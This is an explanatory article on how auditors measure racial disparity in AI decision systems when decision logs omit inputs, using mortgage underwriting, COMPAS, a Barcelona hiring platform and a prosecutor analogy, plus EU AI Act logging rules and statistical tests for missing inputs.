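# Auditing AI decision systems for racial disparity when the log omits inputs the system used

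## What a decision log leaves out, and why prosecutors are a useful comparison

Lenders, employers and public agencies use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a mortgage, a job interview or a welfare payment. An algorithm audit evaluates such a system for the sake of accountability, and the auditor often comes from outside the organization that runs it. Auditors often ask whether the system's decisions differ by race and, if so, why.

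Auditors seldom get access to the system itself. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) looked at audits of public-sector algorithms and found that in most of them the auditor saw only a sample of the system's inputs and outputs. That sample is a decision log, a record of individual decisions with some of the inputs and, where available, each person's race. Some organizations hand over the log, but other auditors have to use legal means to get it. For its 2016 audit of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, the news organization ProPublica filed a public records request. The researchers Koulish and Evans needed court orders to get records of a risk tool at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Organizations remove some fields from the log for privacy, and a third party that compiles the data may never have had all of them.

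An auditor working from a log is also in a weaker position than the social scientists who developed audit studies of discrimination. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes those studies as experiments. In a well-known example, researchers answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with invented résumés and varied the applicants' names, so a difference in callbacks was hard to attribute to anything but the race the name suggested. In many algorithm audits, the auditor varies nothing and compares decisions about real people, who differ in many ways besides race.

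Mortgage lending in the United States provides an example of an ordinary log. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), lenders report the applications they receive, with the decision and the applicant's race. The public version of this file is the modified loan application register (MLAR). *Using MLAR Data*, a guide from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lists 27 fields that the 2018 release withholds for privacy, including the applicant's credit score and the result from any automated underwriting software the lender used. According to Marketplace (2021), reporters at The Markup, an investigative news outlet, found in 2021 that lenders were more likely to deny people of color than white applicants with comparable finances. The reporters accounted for income, neighborhood, debts and the size of the loan relative to the property, but they could not account for credit scores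 because the public data omitted them.

### Three kinds of absence

Someone who calls a log incomplete may mean that it lacks an input the system used, that it lacks information the system never had either, or that it does not record people's race. All three gaps occur in one mortgage study, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024), which uses the confidential HMDA file for 2018 and 2019. That file includes credit scores and underwriting results. Part of the study concerns the underwriting software behind most government-backed mortgages, such as Desktop Underwriter from Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. The lender enters an application, and the software recommends for or against approval. The software is race-blind, meaning that it does not take race as an input, though its other inputs may be correlated with race.

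Desktop Underwriter considers an applicant's liquid reserves, roughly the savings that could cover mortgage payments in a bad month. Even the confidential file does not record them, so they are an unlogged input, meaning information that the system used in its decision but that is missing from the log.

An auditor does not need rent history, however, to explain Desktop Underwriter's recommendations from 2018 and 2019. Fannie Mae now lists a tenant's payment history among the factors the software considers, but the software did not use it in those years, so it cannot have affected the recommendations. Someone who had paid rent on time for ten years got no credit for it, which may be a fair complaint about the software's design, but the auditor does not need the missing data to explain what the software did.

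Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, gives the usual reasons race labels are missing: the organization never collected them, the people assessed declined to provide them, or the records are inconsistent. Without labels, an auditor cannot compute even the raw gap, which is the difference in decision rates between racial groups without controlling for anything. Leaving out unlabeled people can also bias the comparison, because in some settings one group is unlabeled more often than another. In the mortgage data, applicants of unrecorded race were not a neutral sample. Lenders turned them down more often than comparable White applicants, by a margin similar to the one Bhutta and colleagues found for minority applicants.

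In practice, an auditor may not be able to tell which kind of gap a log has. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 entries from the hiring records of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and draw up shortlists for employers. The audit covered gender and national origin rather than race. Gender was missing from 24 percent of the records and country of origin from 14.5 percent. The records contained nothing on candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience, although the platform lets staff filter by experience and staff read the profiles before they choose. The agency kept no record of which filters its staff had applied, and the vendor did not disclose how the platform ranks people. Experience was probably an unlogged input in many of these searches, but nobody could tell which ones.

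### Comparing like with like

If the log holds every decision and every person's race, the auditor can calculate the raw gap by subtracting one group's approval rate from another's. Zaccour and colleagues point out that removing inputs from a log that already contains the system's outputs doesn't change such comparisons. The missing inputs matter when the auditor asks why the gap exists. In Barcelona, the shortlisting rate was 10.27 percent for Spanish candidates and 5.80 percent for candidates from other EU countries. Galdón-Clavell treats the difference as only indicative, partly because the log doesn't record language skills or whether Spain recognizes a candidate's credentials.

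Adjusting for a factor means comparing people who are alike on that factor, and the simplest way is to sort them into groups first. In Barcelona, the vacancies that the process matched to women had an average minimum salary €1,147 below that of the vacancies it matched to men. Women and men might work in different sectors, so Galdón-Clavell compared them sector by sector. The average was still lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors, so the mix of sectors cannot be the whole explanation. Work experience might explain all, some or none of the rest, but it was impossible to tell from the log.

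Sorting stops working when there are many factors, because the groups shrink until hardly anyone has a counterpart. The usual substitute is regression, a statistical method that fits one rule to the whole log and estimates how much the chance of approval changes with each recorded factor while the others stay the same. If race is one of the factors, the figure for race is an adjusted gap, which is the difference in decision rates between racial groups after comparing people alike on chosen inputs. Courts have long dealt with such figures. *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression* (Rubinfeld, 2011), a chapter in a manual for US judges, describes how plaintiffs in employment cases use regression to predict how an employer should have treated its staff, then argue that the difference between the prediction and what happened is the effect of discrimination.

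The strength of that argument depends on the list of factors. Omitted-variable bias is the error that enters an adjusted gap when the comparison leaves out a factor that affects the decision and differs by race. The same error can occur in comparisons unrelated to race. Suppose a supermarket chain pays all its cashiers on one scale, based on length of service, and someone compares two branches using a payroll list that gives job titles but no start dates. One branch opened twenty years ago and the other last spring. Cashiers at the older branch earn more on average because they have been there longer, but the list makes it look as if the branch pays more for the same job. The missing start dates would cause no error if length of service didn't affect pay, or if it were the same at both branches.

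The mortgage software is a real case of this. If lenders had followed its recommendations, the raw gap in denials between Black and White applicants would still have been about 9 percentage points. When Bhutta and colleagues compared applicants with similar credit scores, debts, loan sizes relative to the property and other factors in the file, a gap of 1.5 points remained. The software had no access to race or the applicant's neighborhood, and Bhutta and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to inputs missing from the file, such as liquid reserves. (They grouped scores and ratios into bands, so differences within a band may also account for a little of it.) An auditor who did not know that the software was race-blind could easily have mistaken those 1.5 points for discrimination by the software. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the adjusted gap in the software's recommendations was close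 to zero, even though the file lacked the same inputs for them. On average, those applicants did not differ enough from White applicants in the unlogged inputs for the omission to matter.

### The prosecutor and the missing police report

One of the clearest treatments of this problem comes from outside AI. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) examines whether prosecutors in a large US county discriminate by race when they decide whom to charge. A police officer encounters someone, makes an arrest and writes an incident report. A prosecutor then reads the report and the person's criminal history and decides whether to press charges. The prosecutor did not see the incident and has to rely on the officer's account. Later, an analyst examines the charging decisions using records that may not include the report.

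Before turning to the county's records, Gaebler and colleagues simulated this sequence so that they knew the true amount of discrimination. Their simulated prosecutor decides using only the race stated in the file, the criminal history and the report. An analyst who had all three recovered the true figure for charging, even when the arrests and reports were themselves discriminatory. An analyst who lacked the report got the wrong figure. Neither needed to know what the officer had seen, because that could reach the prosecutor only through the report. The same distinction applies to liquid reserves and rent history. The result concerns only the prosecutor's own contribution. A biased arrest or a slanted report is a separate wrong, and an analyst can measure discrimination in charging correctly without learning anything about it.

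Real case files are messier than simulated ones. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of witness statements that prosecutors read but that are missing from the analyst's files. If such statements are more common in white people's cases, other things being equal, the analyst's comparison will be misleading. The county's data similarly omitted forensic evidence. The county also appeared to record both Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people as "white", so the researchers had to infer who was Hispanic from surnames.

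California's guidance leaves researchers in much the same position as the analyst without the report. Under the California Department of Justice's *Race-Blind Charging Guidelines* (2024), prosecutors first evaluate a case from police reports with names and mentions of race removed, then evaluate it again from the full reports and all available evidence. Accredited research institutions can request anonymized data on these decisions, including some information on suspects' race, but the guidelines do not require prosecutors to hand over the reports or criminal histories.

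Each part of the charging case has a counterpart in an audit of an AI system. The decision log corresponds to the analyst's copy of the case file, which may omit the report that the prosecutor's file contains.

| Charging case | Audit of an AI system | Mortgage software, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | AI system | Desktop Underwriter |
| Decision to charge or not | The system's decision | Recommendation for or against approval |
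| Prosecutor's case file | All the inputs the system used | Credit history, debts, reserves, loan terms and so on |
| Analyst's copy of the case file | Decision log | Confidential HMDA file |
| Incident report, when the analyst lacks it | Unlogged input | Liquid reserves |
| What the officer saw but did not report | Information the system never had | Rent payment history |
| Officer's decision to arrest | Earlier step that determines who reaches the system | First contact with a loan officer, who may discourage weak applicants |
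| Race as the prosecutor perceives it | Race as the log records it | Race in the HMDA file, which the software does not receive |

Prosecutors are a useful comparison because their decisions, like a model's, are based on material that other people prepared. Anyone judging such a decision afterwards needs the information it was based on, which can be much less than the whole truth about the person. The comparison is only partial, because a prosecutor can usually read a person's race in the file, whereas a race-blind system never receives it. A lender could also, in principle, run the same application through the software again, which nobody can do with a prosecutor.

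## Choose which racial disparity to estimate

An estimate is biased if, on average, it would miss its target no matter how many cases the auditor collected, so whether it is biased depends on what the target is. The 1.5-point gap that remained in the mortgage software's recommendations is about right as an estimate of how they differed between Black and white applicants with similar recorded finances. But it is wrong as an estimate of how the software responded to race, because the software was race-blind.

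An auditor who reports a racial disparity may mean the raw gap, the direct effect of race or the unjustified gap. These can differ widely for the same decisions, and an input missing from the log can invalidate an estimate of one without affecting an estimate of another.

### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications from Black people and 2,000 from white people. It places each applicant in a high or a low credit band. Its automated, race-blind rule denies everyone in the low band and anyone in the high band who has low reserves. In the high band, 30 percent of Black applicants and 20 percent of white applicants have low reserves.

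| Invented lender | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Low credit band, all denied | 500 | 700 |
| High credit band | 500 | 1,300 |
| High band with low reserves, denied | 150 | 260 |
| Total denied | 650 (65%) | 960 (48%) |

The lender gives an auditor a log of each applicant's race, credit band and decision, but not their reserves. The auditor can count the 150 and 260 denials in the high band but cannot see the reasons for them.

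### The raw gap

The raw gap is 65 percent minus 48 percent, or 17 percentage points. The lender denied 170 more of its 1,000 Black applicants than it would have at the white denial rate.

The missing reserves do not bias this figure, provided that the log contains every decision and every applicant's race.

If either of those is incomplete, the error can be large. Suppose the lender had lost the files of half the white applicants it approved. The log would then show 960 denials among 1,480 white applicants, just under 65 percent, and the gap would almost disappear. Or suppose the log included every decision but was missing the race of 200 Black applicants who were denied. An auditor who dropped those 200 people would find 450 denials among 800 Black applicants, about 56 percent, and would report a gap of 8 points instead of 17.

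Measuring the raw gap exactly does not identify its cause. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that the central difficulty in regulating discrimination is working out what produced an observed gap. The decision rule may use race or gender explicitly. Its designers may have chosen a prediction target or inputs that put one group at a disadvantage. The rule may also predict badly. Or the gap may have arisen before anyone applied, as when students from poorly funded schools send weaker college applications. At the invented lender, the 17-point raw gap combines the effects of credit bands and reserves without separating them.

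### The direct effect of race

The direct effect of race is how much the decision would change if only the race presented to the decider changed. Nobody can change a person's race and leave the rest of their life as it was, so Gaebler and colleagues instead consider changing the race the prosecutor perceives. They imagine an experiment in which someone edits the incident report after the arrest, replacing "white" with "Black" or the reverse, and alters nothing else.

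For each case, let Y(b) be 1 if the prosecutor would bring charges when the file describes the person as Black, and 0 if not. Let Y(w) be the same for a file that describes the person as white. Let M be 1 if the police arrested the person, so that the case reached the prosecutor. The quantity in the charging study is then

E[Y(b) − Y(w) | M = 1]

where E stands for an average and the part after the bar limits that average to people the police arrested. Gaebler and colleagues call it the second-stage sample average treatment effect. The arrest is the first stage and the charging decision is the second.

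In each case, the difference Y(b) − Y(w) is 1, 0 or −1. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, the prosecutor would charge 8 only if the person were described as Black and 3 only if the person were described as white. The direct effect, which is the average difference, is then 5 percentage points. If the numbers were 8 and 8, it would be zero, even though race had decided 16 cases. An average of zero can therefore mean either that race made no difference to anyone or that it helped some people and hurt as many others.

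The auditor never observes both Y(b) and Y(w) for the same case, because the prosecutor reads only one version of the file. Gaebler and colleagues cite two studies that came close to the ideal experiment. Robertson and colleagues surveyed prosecutors about hypothetical cases and varied the suspect's race, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues ran a field trial that masked race in the police narratives behind real charging decisions. An analyst who has only records must compare different people whose files are alike except for race.

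At the invented lender, the direct effect is zero because the rule doesn't take race as an input, so Y(b) and Y(w) are the same for every applicant. The auditor can work this out from the list of inputs, without any statistics. If a system does take race as an input, someone with access to it could change that input and observe the result. This is one reason Kleinberg and colleagues think discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision.

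In US law, the nearest counterpart to the direct effect is disparate treatment, which means acting with a discriminatory purpose. Gaebler and colleagues describe the two as closely related, but one can occur without the other. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2019) point out in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* that a constitutional claim of disparate treatment typically needs evidence beyond statistics to succeed, such as a document in which an official admits an illegitimate motive.

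A policy can also have a discriminatory purpose when race has no direct effect on its decisions, as in a race-blind design. Jung and colleagues give the example of redlining, the historical practice of refusing mortgages to people from minority neighborhoods. A lender could do this without looking at any applicant's race, so changing the race on an application would not have changed the decision. An analyst who compared Black and white applicants from the same neighborhood would find no discrimination, even though the lender may have adopted the policy to exclude Black borrowers.

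### The unjustified gap

The unjustified gap is the racial disparity that remains among people who are alike on the factors the decision may legitimately depend on. It corresponds to disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, regardless of intent.

The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power had required a high school diploma for promotion since 1955, which shut out most of its Black employees. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with how well people did the job, and it held the requirement unlawful without finding that the company had meant to discriminate. Race had no direct effect through this requirement, since changing the race on an employee's file would not have changed whether that person had a diploma. But the unjustified gap was large, because the company turned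 down Black employees who could do the work as well as the white employees it promoted.

To measure such a gap, an auditor has to decide what makes two people comparable. Jung and colleagues use risk, so in lending they would compare the approval rates of Black and white applicants who are equally likely to default. Choosing and measuring that standard is a separate problem, but the example of the invented lender shows how much the measured gap depends on it.

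Suppose first that credit band predicts repayment well and that reserves add nothing to the prediction. Black and white applicants in the high band are then equally good risks, yet the rule denies 30 percent of the Black applicants and 20 percent of the white applicants. This gap is 10 percentage points in the high band, which holds 60 percent of all applicants, and zero in the low band, so it averages 6 points. The lender is denying people for a reason unrelated to repayment, and that reason affects Black applicants more often.

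Now assume that people with low reserves default more often, enough to justify denying them. An applicant with low reserves is then no longer comparable to one with ample reserves. The rule treats applicants with the same credit band and reserves alike, so the unjustified gap is zero. If instead credit band and reserves were as irrelevant to repayment as the diploma was to the work at Duke Power, the whole 17 points would be unjustified.

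The decisions and the log are identical in all these versions, so an auditor who adjusts for credit band, the only recorded factor, gets a 6-point disparity every time.

| What the auditor wants to know | True value | Error in the 6-point estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 17 points | 11 points too low |
| Direct effect of race | 0 | 6 points too high |
| Unjustified gap, if only credit band is a legitimate factor | 6 points | None |
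| Unjustified gap, if credit band and reserves are both legitimate | 0 | 6 points too high |

If the 6-point figure is meant to estimate the direct effect, an auditor is right to warn that the missing reserves have inflated it. But if it is meant to estimate the unjustified gap, and reserves have no bearing on repayment, that warning is wrong, and adjusting for reserves would make the estimate worse. The auditor cannot determine from the log whether reserves bear on repayment, because it does not record who repaid.

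### Disparate impact in US law in 2025 and 2026

Federal agencies largely abandoned disparate impact in 2025 and 2026, but courts can still hear such claims. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that in December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the disparate-impact provisions in its rules for federally funded programs. In a notice of January 14, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to remove its own rules on discriminatory effects and leave the question to the courts (HUD (2026)). The main change for lenders came on April 22, 2026, when the CFPB removed the "effects test" from its credit discrimination rules and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). In June the Justice Department announced an opinion that the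 Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's disparate-impact guidelines for employers are unconstitutional. Under that opinion, a claimant must show that a specific hiring practice caused the unequal outcomes and must identify an equally effective practice that would reduce them. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not amend the employment statute or end private and state-law claims. In housing, the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims (NCSHA, *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group are challenging the CFPB's rule in court, as Rouzer (2026) announced on October 29 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. An estimate of the unjustified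 gap may therefore be of little use to a federal regulator but matter a great deal to a private plaintiff or a state.

### Which stage of the process

The same people often pass through several decisions, and a disparity at one of them may be absent at another. Gaebler and colleagues contrast the direct effect in charging with what they call the total effect, which covers the arrest as well:

E[Y(b, M(b)) − Y(w, M(w))]

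M(b) is whether the officer would arrest the person if the officer perceived them as Black, and Y(b, M(b)) is whether the person would face charges if the officer and the prosecutor both perceived them as Black. The terms with w are defined the same way for perception as white. Someone who isn't arrested cannot face charges, so their Y is zero. The average now runs over everyone the police stopped, not only those they arrested.

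Suppose the police stop 1,000 people. They would arrest 300 if they perceived everyone as Black and 200 if they perceived everyone as white. The prosecutor charges half of those arrested, whatever their race. The direct effect of race on charging is zero. The total effect is 5 percentage points, because 150 of the 1,000 would face charges in the first case and 100 in the second. An analyst with perfect charging records would correctly find no direct effect but could not detect the total effect, since people whom the police let go may leave no record.

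The total effect is also an incomplete measure of discrimination, because it covers only what happens after a chosen starting point. Gaebler and colleagues note that officers choose whom to stop and, before that, where to patrol, perhaps because of who lives there. If the process starts when an officer first notices someone, the total effect in the example is only the effect of the later stages. Gaebler and colleagues see no statistical reason to prefer one starting point, and different ones suit different purposes. Similarly, if the invented lender's staff discouraged Black callers from applying, those people would not be among the 1,000 applicants, and none of the figures calculated so far would reflect what happened to them.

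The Barcelona hiring audit shows how the choice of stage can change the result. Galdón-Clavell divides hiring into seven stages, from the employer's description of the vacancy to the employer's final choice. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who compared only registered candidates with hires would have reported that men and women did equally well.

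The shortlisting results differed from the hiring results, and Galdón-Clavell treats this contrast as the audit's central finding. For vacancies paying between €15,000 and €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43 percent of women and 9.45 percent of men. For full-time jobs the figures were 9.00 and 11.87 percent, while for part-time jobs women did slightly better than men. Part of the contrast arises because these shortlisting figures are split by pay and hours and the hiring figures are not. But the shortlisting gap also appeared without that split, at about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and under 1.3 in 2022, so the size of the gap depends on the year as well as the stage of selection.

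Incomplete gender labels and hiring outcomes also weaken the finding of equal hiring. The agency does not systematically collect data on what happens after it sends a shortlist to an employer.

Shortlisting rates by national origin were 10.27 percent for Spanish candidates and 5.80 percent for candidates from other EU countries. At the next stage, the agency forwarded 0.518 percent of Spanish candidates and 0.200 percent of other EU candidates to employers. Galdón-Clavell measures disparities as ratios, and by that measure the disparity grew, because the other EU candidates' rate fell from 56.5 percent of the Spanish rate at shortlisting to 38.6 percent at forwarding. In percentage points, the disparity shrank from 4.5 to 0.3, because the agency forwarded so few people of any origin. An auditor who reports that a gap widened or narrowed between stages has to specify the measure.

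The forwarding rates also combine two steps, much as the total effect combines arrest and charging. If the percentages at both stages are shares of the same pool of candidates, the agency forwarded about 5.0 percent of shortlisted Spanish candidates and 3.4 percent of shortlisted EU candidates. The later step thus added to the disparity, since the EU rate was about 68 percent of the Spanish rate, and the rest of the disparity came from the shortlist. The numbers for candidates from outside the EU are too uncertain for this calculation. Galdón-Clavell gives the size of that group as 242 and its forwarding rate as 0.077 percent, but one person in 242 is about 0.4 percent, so the two figures cannot refer to the same pool.

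The records allow no estimate for the search stage. When staff searched the platform, it returned the matching profiles, and nobody recorded the ones it left out. Staff could filter by sex and age, among other things. If someone had filtered a search by sex, that would have been the plainest kind of direct effect of gender, but neither the filter nor the people it excluded would appear in the log.

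## Find out which inputs the log omits

Many auditors start with a description of the inputs the system can use and a log of the inputs someone chose to keep. Any input that appears in the description but not in the log may have been used without being logged. The logged decisions can then confirm that an input is missing, but they rarely show which one.

### Compare the log with the documentation

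The auditor lists every input in the system's documentation and marks the ones that have a column in the log. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) does this for COMPAS, the reoffending tool that ProPublica audited. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, collects 137 variables through a questionnaire. It combines answers on related topics into subscales, then takes a weighted sum of the subscales and two age variables, and it keeps the weights secret. COMPAS produces one score for the risk of any new crime and another for the risk of a violent one. Rudin and colleagues used ProPublica's data on Broward County, Florida, and added probation records from the county clerk.

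| COMPAS subscale | Score that uses it | Items in the subscale | Items the researchers could compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General | 4 | 4 |
| Substance abuse | General | 10 | 0 |
| Vocation and education | General and violent | 12 | 0 |
| History of violence | Violent | 9 | 8 |
| History of noncompliance | Violent | 5 | 3 |

Rudin and colleagues could compute only 4 of the 26 subscale items behind the general score and 11 of the 26 behind the violent one. Most of the missing items concern work, schooling and drug use. One question on the form is about how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above minimum wage, and the researchers regard such questions as direct proxies for socioeconomic status. They also expected the two subscales that were missing entirely to be highly correlated with race.

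A column in the log may have the same name as an input but contain different data. Derived scores are a common example, because a log can contain the inputs to a score without the formula, or the score without its inputs. The researchers had all four items on criminal involvement but did not know how Northpointe combined them. The published COMPAS score, a whole number from 1 to 10, also depends on how the raw score ranks against a local population. If Northpointe changed that population, a defendant's score could change even if the defendant's answers stayed the same.

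Credit bureau data raise a different problem because bureaus keep updating their files. Suppose a lender denies someone in March on a credit score of 640, and the score has risen to 700 by September, when the lender exports the log. If the export takes the current score, the denial will be hard to explain because the log will show good credit. The auditor needs the value that the system used, even if that value was wrong. For example, someone entered incorrect data on the COMPAS form of a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez, who was then refused parole. A corrected entry would describe him more accurately, but an auditor would need the original to explain his score.

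Logs often record only part of the free text a system used. A hiring system may read a whole résumé while the log records only a job title and years of experience. A system built on a language model may also search an organization's files and add what it finds to the applicant's material. These retrieved documents are also inputs, and the organization may have edited or deleted them since, so the auditor should check whether the log identifies the exact passages the system retrieved.

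The model version and the decision threshold are easy to overlook because they are not facts about the applicant. If a lender raises its minimum score from 620 to 640 in June, an applicant with 630 meets the minimum in May but not in July. If a larger share of Black applicants than of other applicants applied after the change, its effect would look like unequal treatment in a log that records neither the threshold nor the date.

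### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require logging for high-risk AI systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring, but the logging rule does not generally require a record of the inputs to each decision. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online copy as of April 2026, requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically. The recorded events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the product after its release, and to let the organization using the system monitor its operation, but the rule does not list explaining individual decisions as a purpose.

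Article 12(3) mentions input data only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Those systems must be able to record the times of each use, the database they searched, the people who verified the results, and the input data that led to a match. The rule does not require a record of the faces they failed to match, and without those an auditor could not tell whether the system misses people of one race more often.

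The detail is supposed to come from ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that builds on it. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the Act.

Both drafts are mainly about monitoring risk. *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), from the European standards body CEN, defines traceability as being able to verify from the logs that a system ran as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition by showing which credit model ran in March, without recording any applicant's income. The draft's table of contents lists an "Input data" clause only under remote biometric identification.

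CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 released for comment, lists inputs among the things a log "can include". Its firmer requirement covers inputs relevant to detecting events, and engineers select those events according to risk. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association that sells consulting on the subject, describes the required contents as error codes, failed operations, recovery steps, timestamps and similar details. An ordinary loan denial involves no error, so a log limited to such details may omit the inputs behind it. The ISO/IEC draft also requires technical documentation that specifies the log's data structures and justifies the choice of events and the limits set for privacy. An auditor should ask for that documentation, since it may explain why a field is absent.

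Neither standard is finished in its European form. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European bodies responsible, adopted exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including permission to skip the final formal vote after a positive public enquiry. But prEN 18229-1 only reached the enquiry stage on May 28, 2026, and CEN lists its publication date as May 30, 2027. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had become a final draft by June. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official Luxembourg list, still showed both standards as under development. By November, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards institute, listed the European version as a final draft and the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that the international text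 is complete or nearly so.

The Act's high-risk duties also do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists by purpose, including hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until the duties apply, an auditor will mostly depend on what an organization chose to log.

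### Look for identical inputs with different outputs

If a system applies one fixed rule to only the logged inputs, two people with the same logged inputs must get the same output. An auditor can search for pairs of people who match on every logged input but received different outputs. Each such pair means that the system used an unlogged input, someone changed the model or threshold between the two decisions, the output is partly random, or the log contains a mistake.

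The invented lender's log fails this check. It records only one input, the credit band, yet the lender approved 1,390 of the 1,800 applicants in the high band and denied the other 410, so credit band cannot be the whole rule. The lender denied all 1,200 applicants in the low band, so there are no conflicts there. That does not prove the log is complete for them, because the lender's software may also have read their reserves without this changing any decision.

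Dates help separate the explanations. If applicants with the same inputs all got approvals before June 1 and denials afterwards, the lender probably changed the model or threshold. If approvals and denials alternate within a single week, an unlogged input or randomness is more likely. Accidental repeats can also help. Some people in the Broward County data had several COMPAS scores from the same day, distinguished only by an identification number, and Rudin and colleagues kept the score with the largest identification number. If such scores differ, the auditor should suspect a re-entered answer or an unstable calculation before anything about the person.

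Identical scores can also be informative. Among people of the same age with no recorded criminal history, the researchers found as many as seven with exactly the same raw score for violent risk. A system with much randomness would not produce such ties.

The check works poorly when the log is too coarse or too detailed. If the log rounds income to the nearest $10,000 but the system uses exact income, many conflicts will come from the rounding. The check finds nothing when the log has fifty precise columns, because hardly any two people match. In that case, the auditor needs a model that can learn from people who are similar but not identical.

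### Check whether two models make their errors together

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, proposed such a test for logs that also record what happened afterwards, such as whether a borrower defaulted. It does not require access to the system. The auditor goes through these steps:

1. Train one model, the mimic, to predict the system's score from the logged inputs.
2. Train another, the outcome model, to predict the real outcome from the same inputs.
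3. For each person, measure how far the mimic missed the score and how far the outcome model missed the outcome.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of errors.

If the system used an unlogged input that also helps predict the outcome, both models lack that input. They should tend to make errors on the same people, so the correlation between their errors should be positive.

A modified version of the invented lender illustrates this. Suppose its software gives high-band applicants a score of 80 if they have ample reserves and 50 if they don't, and the lender, as an experiment, lends to all 1,800 of them. The auditor's log still has only the credit band, so the mimic predicts the average score, about 73, for everyone. It misses by 7 points for people with ample reserves and by 23 for people with low reserves. Suppose also that 5 percent of those with ample reserves default, compared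 with 40 percent of those with low reserves. The outcome model predicts the average chance of default, 13 percent, for everyone. Counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0, it misses by an average of 0.17 for people with ample reserves and 0.43 for people with low reserves. Both models do worse on people with low reserves, so their errors are correlated.

Tan and colleagues ran the test on four risk scores. For COMPAS, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, and two rank-based measures were also positive. The other three were a loan rating from the online lender Lending Club, a Chicago police score for involvement in shootings, and a simple score for whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. No Pearson interval for these three went above 0.03. The rank-based intervals for Chicago were just above zero, at 0.01 to 0.03 and 0.01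 to 0.02, which Tan and colleagues treat as little evidence of a missing input.

Two of those three results are weak evidence that the test can detect omitted inputs, because a near-zero result was expected in both. Tan and colleagues calculated the New York score themselves from three fields in the data, using another team's published formula. Their mimic reproduced it almost perfectly, which left practically no errors to correlate with anything. In Chicago, the police had published 16 fields and stated that the model used eight of them. The other eight, which included race and sex, had no importance in the mimic. An auditor can run a harder trial on any log by removing an input the system is known to use, rerunning the test and comparing the results to see whether it detects the omission.

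A correlation of 0.1 is also small, and it doesn't measure how important the missing input is. The two models can make errors together when nothing is missing, for example because both have too few older people to learn from. In the Broward County data, only 0.5 percent of people were over 70.

For COMPAS, the mimic's errors are stronger evidence that the log omits inputs. The mimic's typical error (the root mean square error) was about 2 points on the 1–10 scale. Tan and colleagues tried four kinds of model, from a simple linear one to a random forest, which can learn complicated rules, and none had an error below 2.00. Adding about 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on just 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. If COMPAS were a fixed rule applied to the recorded inputs, a flexible model trained on more examples should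 have predicted its scores more accurately.

The correlation test fails to detect an input that the system uses but that does not predict the outcome. Suppose that 13 percent of people at the invented lender default, whatever their reserves. The mimic is still off by 23 points for people with low reserves, but the outcome model now has the same average error, 0.23, for everyone, so the correlation is zero. This is a serious flaw because an auditor looking for an unjustified gap most needs to know about this kind of input.

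The auditor should therefore report the mimic's error alongside the correlation. If the error is large but there is no correlation, the system may rely on something irrelevant to the outcome, or the mimic may be too simple. The auditor can measure the mimic's error even when the log has no outcomes, as is usual in lending, where nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### The dispute over COMPAS and race

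ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, based partly on a regression on 6,172 people. The regression estimated the chance that COMPAS would rate someone medium or high risk instead of low, controlling for sex, age band, number of prior offenses, whether the charge was a misdemeanor, and whether the person reoffended within two years. In the version that Rudin and colleagues reprint, the coefficient for Black defendants is 0.477 (standard error 0.069), so their odds of a medium or high rating were about 1.6 times those of white defendants who matched them on the other factors. If a white defendant had a 30 percent chance of that rating, a matching Black defendant's chance would be about 41 percent.

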